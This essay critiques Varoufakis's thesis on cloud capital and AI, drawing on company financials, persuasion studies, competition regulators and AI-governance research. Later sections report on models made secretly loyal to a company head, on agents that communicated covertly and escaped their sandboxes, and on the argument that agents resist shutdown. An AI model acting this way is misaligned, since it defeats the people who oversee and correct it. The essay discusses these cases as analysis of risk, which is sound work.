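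In February 2025, a month after Varoufakis had described Alexa as a free service that DeepSeek couldn't undercut, Amazon announced Alexa+, an AI version that costs $19.99 a month or is free to Prime members. By his definition, an Alexa+ subscription is a commodity. The price may be mainly a way to get people to join Prime, which would fit his theory, since Prime members have more reason to shop at Amazon. But it still fits poorly with his reply to Snow that the purchases Alexa prompts make up for its multibillion-dollar losses. If those purchases were very profitable, Amazon would have less reason to charge anyone for the assistant.

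Varoufakis's account of Instacart was out of date when he published it. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative reported on an experiment in which more than 400 volunteers checked the prices of the same groceries at the same time. Some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did. Instacart said that it varied prices at random and didn't use personal data, and later that month it ended all such price tests. In February 2026, and again in August, Varoufakis still described the practice in the present tense, as one that learned each customer's habits. The experiment shows that shoppers can face different prices without knowing it, but not that the software had calculated what each of them would pay. Instacart also ended the tests within weeks of the bad publicity, which counts against his description of the system as "irresistible".

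### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

The best evidence on AI persuasion concerns politics rather than shopping. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models and measured how far their opinions moved. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

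This supports Varoufakis's view that companies can build machines that change people's minds, but not his explanation of how they do it. He thinks the power comes from knowing each user intimately, and in this experiment that knowledge added little. But a short political conversation is a poor test of the influence an assistant might gain over years of doing someone's shopping.

Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice versions and to different kinds of conversation (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Those who used it most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. Neither study measured whether attachment makes people spend more or stay with a worse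 product, the link Varoufakis's theory depends on.

### The business that was supposed to die

Varoufakis says companies that go on selling AI will have to switch to cloud rent or perish. Their latest results, in billions of dollars, look like this:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Anthropic, operating result | +1.0 | −0.6 |
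| OpenAI, revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating result | −10.1 | −10.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. Dina (2026) notes in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

Anthropic is the harder case for him. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to twelve times that a year later, so its growth has been far from linear. Its operating loss of $567 million includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion comes mostly from an accounting charge on its convertible notes.

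The same accounts offer him some support. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% over the quarter, after 144% in the one before, and the increase was also smaller in dollars. According to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), $70 billion of the company's future commitments falls due within 12 months. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out of money, but it does need sales to keep growing.

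OpenAI looks more like the company he describes. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, down from $2.50 in the second, but its costs still rose by about $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion. If both kept rising by those amounts each quarter, OpenAI would never stop losing money. If they kept growing at the same percentage rates, revenue would overtake costs in about a year. One quarter of growth isn't enough evidence to tell which is more likely.

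AI firms do compete on price. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. According to Dina, Bloomberg gave "aggressive price cuts" as one reason for OpenAI's renewed growth. So far, lower prices have brought in enough extra business for revenue to rise, whereas revenue would fall if free rivals were destroying the market.

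Free models have also stayed close behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Customers still paid Anthropic and OpenAI $27 billion in a single quarter, perhaps because they value those three months highly, or because they want reliability, support and tools that a free download doesn't include. A business that downloads an open-weight model also needs chips to run it, and unless it buys its own, it will probably rent them from one of the companies that own most of the world's supply.

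## How does his thesis compare with AI-governance concerns about concentrated power?

Competition authorities also worry about AI companies' dependence on the firms that own the computers. But they want to repair markets, which Varoufakis thinks the platforms have already replaced. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how society should control AI, have two other fears. A few people might use AI to seize a state, or the most capable systems might escape human control.

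| | Who holds the power | Over whom | How they get it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varoufakis's thesis | Owners of cloud capital | Users, workers and sellers | Controlling access and shaping desires | Interoperability, then shared ownership |
| Market concentration | Cloud companies | AI developers and customers | Investments, scarce chips, costly switching | Merger control, easier switching |
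| AI-enabled coup | AI company bosses, heads of state, generals | Everyone in the country | Replacing people who could refuse orders | Audits, shared access, several suppliers |
| Loss of control | AI systems | Everyone, including the owners | Pursuing goals that nobody intended | Testing, limits on autonomy, a ban on superintelligence |

### Landlord, shareholder and rival

In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The partnerships included more than $20 billion of investment, and all three cloud companies were also building their own AI models. The same company can therefore rent computing power to an AI developer, hold shares in it and compete with it.

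The cloud companies had gained, to varying degrees, "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights" over their partners, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). They could also see technical and business information that their rivals might not get. For example, a cloud company that knows how many chips a developer has booked for the spring can guess when the developer's next model is due. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that such deals could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI.

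This was a study, not a lawsuit, and two commissioners supported it only in part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) stressed AI's potential to increase innovation and growth. Exclusivity also looks like less of a problem now that Anthropic rents from several competing suppliers.

Ordinary cloud customers still find it hard to switch. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services, and that technical obstacles and charges for moving data discouraged customers from leaving. That November the European Commission began investigating whether to bring both companies' cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms.

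Varoufakis also cares about how hard it is to leave a platform, but these measures wouldn't help the people he is most concerned about. Even if Anthropic could easily change cloud providers, the bicycle manufacturer in the earlier example would still pay the platform €40 of every €100 sale.

In his book, Varoufakis gives two reasons why ordinary regulation can't control the platforms. He says price controls are irrelevant when a service is free or already the cheapest available. He also thinks Amazon would be much harder to break up than Standard Oil, the American oil monopoly, whose refineries and petrol stations could become regional companies. His point about prices holds for shoppers, but sellers pay a commission, which a regulator could cap. If the cap were €30, the manufacturer would keep €15 from each bicycle instead of €5. A government could also separate Amazon's shop from its server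 business, although the shop could still charge the same commission.

### A coup with fewer people to persuade

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who obey and workers who turn up. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this limit on power by replacing those people.

The limit matters because a plot that needs more people is more likely to be reported. If a plot needs 20 officers and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With two officers, it is 81%.

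Davidson and colleagues describe several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could instead tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would do the same to their successors, until an army bought some of them. Or a few people could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the state's existing military robots. The plotters might not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

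All this assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at such work, which Davidson and colleagues said in April 2025 was far beyond the systems of the time. They also assume that a company could run many copies of it. They use an Epoch AI projection that the largest AI company will have computing power equal to about 100 million H100 chips by 2030, roughly 60 times what OpenAI was using in December 2025. Those 100 million chips would perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for a human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so if AI were as efficient as a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of an expert. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even one million copies would be a workforce about the size of a large country's army.

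Varoufakis's cloudalists always depend on people, because their platforms are worth little without users who post, rate and buy. Those users have some power if they act together, which he hopes they will do online. A boycott could badly hurt Amazon, but it would do little to a ruler whose soldiers, officials and workers were all machines. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about strikes and civil disobedience.

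They also think competition isn't enough. The danger is much greater if one AI project is far ahead, but it remains serious with several, because an executive or official could misuse any project's systems. Splitting the three cloud companies' business among ten firms would therefore not remove the danger.

### Who is taking over whom?

Varoufakis comes closest to the fear of concentrated power when he writes about the state. In *Palantir and the New Order* (2026), he compares techlordism, the cloudalists' ideology, to the neoliberalism that once served financiers, with an all-knowing algorithm in place of the market. He argues that techlordism justifies replacing "fallible, recalcitrant humans", connecting private systems to the tax office and the Pentagon, and taking over Wall Street's business.

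The word "recalcitrant" comes close to Davidson and colleagues' point that a person who can refuse an order is a check on whoever gives it. But Varoufakis says companies replace people because doing so brings in more cloud rent, and a company could have that motive without wanting to run the country.

His main example is Palantir, an American company co-founded by Peter Thiel that sells data-analysis software to armies and government agencies. Much of the article is a hostile paraphrase of a Palantir tweet. He calls this "reading between the lines". The paraphrase conveys his opinion of the company vividly but is poor evidence of what Palantir intends or controls.

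In a column written soon after DeepSeek's release, Varoufakis argues more concretely that small drones with facial recognition are far cheaper than heavy bombers, and that leaders find it easier to justify sending them. He thinks this is why Palantir's stock market value has overtaken that of Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets. The claim about drones is plausible, but a company's market value reflects what investors expect to earn, not how much power it has over a government. Software sold to an army under contract is also a commodity by his own definition, so Palantir is an odd example of cloud capital.

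*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own unreleased models, better explains how such a supplier could gain power without planning to. Governments might come to rely so heavily on a company's AI for critical strategic work that they could not manage without it. To apply this to Palantir, one would need to know which tasks the Pentagon could not do if the contract ended.

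In at least one case, the state has overruled an AI company. Dubach's *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* describes how a US directive in June 2026 cut off every non-American from an Anthropic model, and in practice Americans lost access too. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Varoufakis's book that Western states were "too weak" to stop cloud capital from taking over. He could reply that states are now merging with cloud capital, but a government that can shut off a company's product has much more power than the company in that relationship. The case fits better with the concerns of Davidson and colleagues, who fear heads of state as much as chief executives.

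Varoufakis also writes in the book that Xi Jinping put strict limits on cloudalists such as Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and that only the Chinese Communist Party can keep such people in check. He knows this is uncomfortable, since he describes Chinese technology companies helping government agencies watch people through facial recognition.

### When the owner doesn't want it either

Varoufakis thinks AI is dangerous mainly because it increases the economic, political and military power of people who are already powerful, according to *Ya yapay zeka kontrolden çıkarsa?* (Avjîn, 2026), an article in the Turkish-language newspaper *Yeni Özgür Politika*. The article reports on a conversation about the fear of runaway AI between Varoufakis and Wolfgang Münchau, a German writer on economics, on 16 September 2026 in *The Econoclasts*, the podcast they present together.

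Varoufakis's example was an AI agent, a program that can run commands as well as suggest them. A chatbot may explain how to get past a firewall, but a person has to run the commands. An agent can run them itself, and people may then say that the AI attacked on its own. Varoufakis objects that engineers gave the agent permission to act. He says they could have required human approval, restricted its access or blocked some commands, and he asks why they didn't.

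He made a similar argument about an attack on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed many children and raised questions about AI's role in choosing the target. Blaming the AI, he said, hides the people who built the system and those who made the final decision under time pressure. In a March episode of The Econoclasts (2026), he and Münchau had discussed how companies like Palantir offer what the programme's description calls "absolution from accountability".

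Varoufakis is right that someone is responsible for giving an agent its powers, but an owner can restrict an agent's access, as he recommends, and still lose control of it. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that found ways to communicate through shared infrastructure during cybersecurity tests and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. Although OpenAI had restricted their access, agents eventually got out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

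More capable systems could be harder to stop. An agent usually can't reach its goal if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown even if nobody told it to value its own survival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of the debate, lists this argument among the reasons people give for expecting a loss of control. The argument applies whether the agent is owned by Amazon, a government or a workers' cooperative.

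Fortunato's explanation is also compatible with Varoufakis's concern. Each decision to hand a task to an AI agent can be sensible, but together these decisions can leave people formally in charge without effective control. Agents pursue the rewards that companies set, and companies respond to markets and to rivalry between states. Ownership therefore affects how much risk a company takes, but a better owner would still have to solve the technical problem.

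The podcast also discussed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wants governments to regulate the big AI companies. Varoufakis doesn't believe safety concerns fully explain this, and thinks such companies want rules that keep newcomers out. Münchau allowed that Amodei may be sincere but said his warnings can't be separated from his company's interests. The episode list for UnHerd's *The Econoclasts* summarises what appears to be the same conversation more harshly, calling the warnings "tricks for regulatory capture", or ways for companies to bend regulation to their own advantage.

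Companies do have this motive, but we can't judge from it whether the danger is real. Companies that make fire doors gain from fire regulations, and fires are still a real danger. Münchau also doubts that anyone can calculate a 10% chance of human extinction. He may well be right, but then nobody can say that the risk is close to zero either.

A human coup and a loss of control over AI could also happen together. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post by Davidson and colleagues on the forum LessWrong about their report, argued that anyone using AI to seize power would have to trust it with that power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would give it an opening to pursue them. Davidson and colleagues accept that such a coup might succeed only until the AI removed the coup's leader.

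### Remedies that get in each other's way

In his February 2026 essay, Varoufakis proposed interoperability and the repeal of laws that increase Big Tech's power as early steps, followed later by a public digital payment system and new property rights over data and cloud capital. He seems to have become more hopeful about interoperability since the book, in which he asked how a government could force Twitter to share a user's old posts and photos with a competitor.

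Interoperability would make it easier to leave a platform, but it wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty in a military robot. To detect such loyalties, Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to examine models, their training data and the code that trained them. They also want security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with a model. These measures wouldn't affect Amazon's commissions. Neither would a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the algorithms behind cloud rent are older and much simpler.

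Some remedies for one danger would make another worse, and open-weight models are the clearest case. They let a small company or a poor country use AI without Silicon Valley's permission, and no government can switch off a downloaded copy. According to Avjîn, Varoufakis contrasts America's closed models, which concentrate economic power, with China's open ones, which he links to robots and manufacturing. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a single person could cause a loss of control by releasing a capable agent without safeguards. If the best open models are about three months behind, as Raschka calculated, a dangerous ability could be available to everyone about three months after the leading companies develop it.

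As a compromise, Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the best models, which spreads the benefits while keeping the models secure. But whoever runs the servers can withdraw that access. Downloading a model removes only part of this dependence because, as Dubach points out, chips, cloud services and updates would still be hard to replace.

Licensing has the opposite problem, because it can burden small companies more than large ones. If a government required every developer to pass a €10 million safety audit before releasing a powerful model, a company with €10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with €20 million would spend half. Varoufakis and Münchau make this complaint, and some AI-governance researchers share it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that leading companies or countries might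 use a temporary advantage to shape regulation and make their power permanent. A government could avoid much of the harm by requiring audits only for models trained with enormous amounts of compute, which few start-ups can afford, but it would have to keep revising the threshold as training became cheaper.

More competition can also increase risk. Davidson and colleagues expect military rivalry to encourage armies to adopt autonomous weapons too quickly, and companies racing each other have a similar reason to cut testing short. A single public project could go more slowly, but it would put the best AI under one set of leaders. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralisation unless it is needed to reduce other risks.

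Concentrated ownership of chips also makes regulation easier. Inspectors enforcing a licence or a ban would deal with only a few big owners. If thousands of small companies owned the same chips, as Varoufakis might prefer, each would have less power, but a forbidden training project would be easier to hide.

### Votes for staff, juries for everyone else

Varoufakis's final remedy is social ownership, which raises the worry that the state would replace the cloudalists. In the last chapter of *Technofeudalism*, he responds by proposing that companies be given to their employees and that citizens drawn by lot oversee public institutions.

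Each employee would get one share and one vote, which they couldn't sell. Staff would vote on strategy, pricing and how to divide the company's revenue among fixed costs, research, equal basic pay and bonuses. Jeff Bezos would have the same vote at Amazon as a warehouse worker. Varoufakis expects people to find collective decisions unwieldy in companies with more than about 500 staff, so they would break up the largest companies themselves.

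The central bank would give everyone a free digital wallet and pay a basic income into it. People would also pay small sums for apps that are now free, and developers would have to buy any data they needed from users who agreed to sell it. This is meant to end the business of selling users' attention. Because the central bank would hold a record of most payments, a jury of randomly chosen citizens and experts would monitor the bank and protect people's privacy. Similar panels would rate companies' social conduct, and a company with persistently low ratings could lose its registration after a public inquiry.

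Varoufakis prefers lotteries to elections because he thinks elections produce powerful hierarchies. A randomly selected jury is harder to capture than a permanent regulator, since nobody knows in advance whom to bribe or lobby, but its members would depend on experts for anything technical. Davidson and colleagues think hidden loyalties in AI systems could be very hard even for specialist oversight bodies to detect, so a jury overseeing AI would need the independent audits they recommend.

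Employee ownership is a weaker answer. The users whose unpaid contributions build up a platform would get no vote in the company. If Amazon's staff owned Amazon, they could keep charging the bicycle manufacturer €40 and share the money among themselves. He recognises that cloud capital would be just as powerful under its new owners, so he adds the juries and the end of free services.

AI also undermines the idea that small companies have little power. A lab with 500 employees might direct a million AI workers, and each employee's vote would then control far more than a vote at a car factory. Existing staff could vote against automating their jobs, but a new lab could start small and stay that way.

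The state would not disappear either. A national assembly of randomly chosen citizens would help draft laws, but Parliament would still pass them and a government would still command the police and the army. The chapter sets out plans for companies, money, land and legislation, but not for the armed forces. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Varoufakis could add these rules to his scheme without changing the rest.
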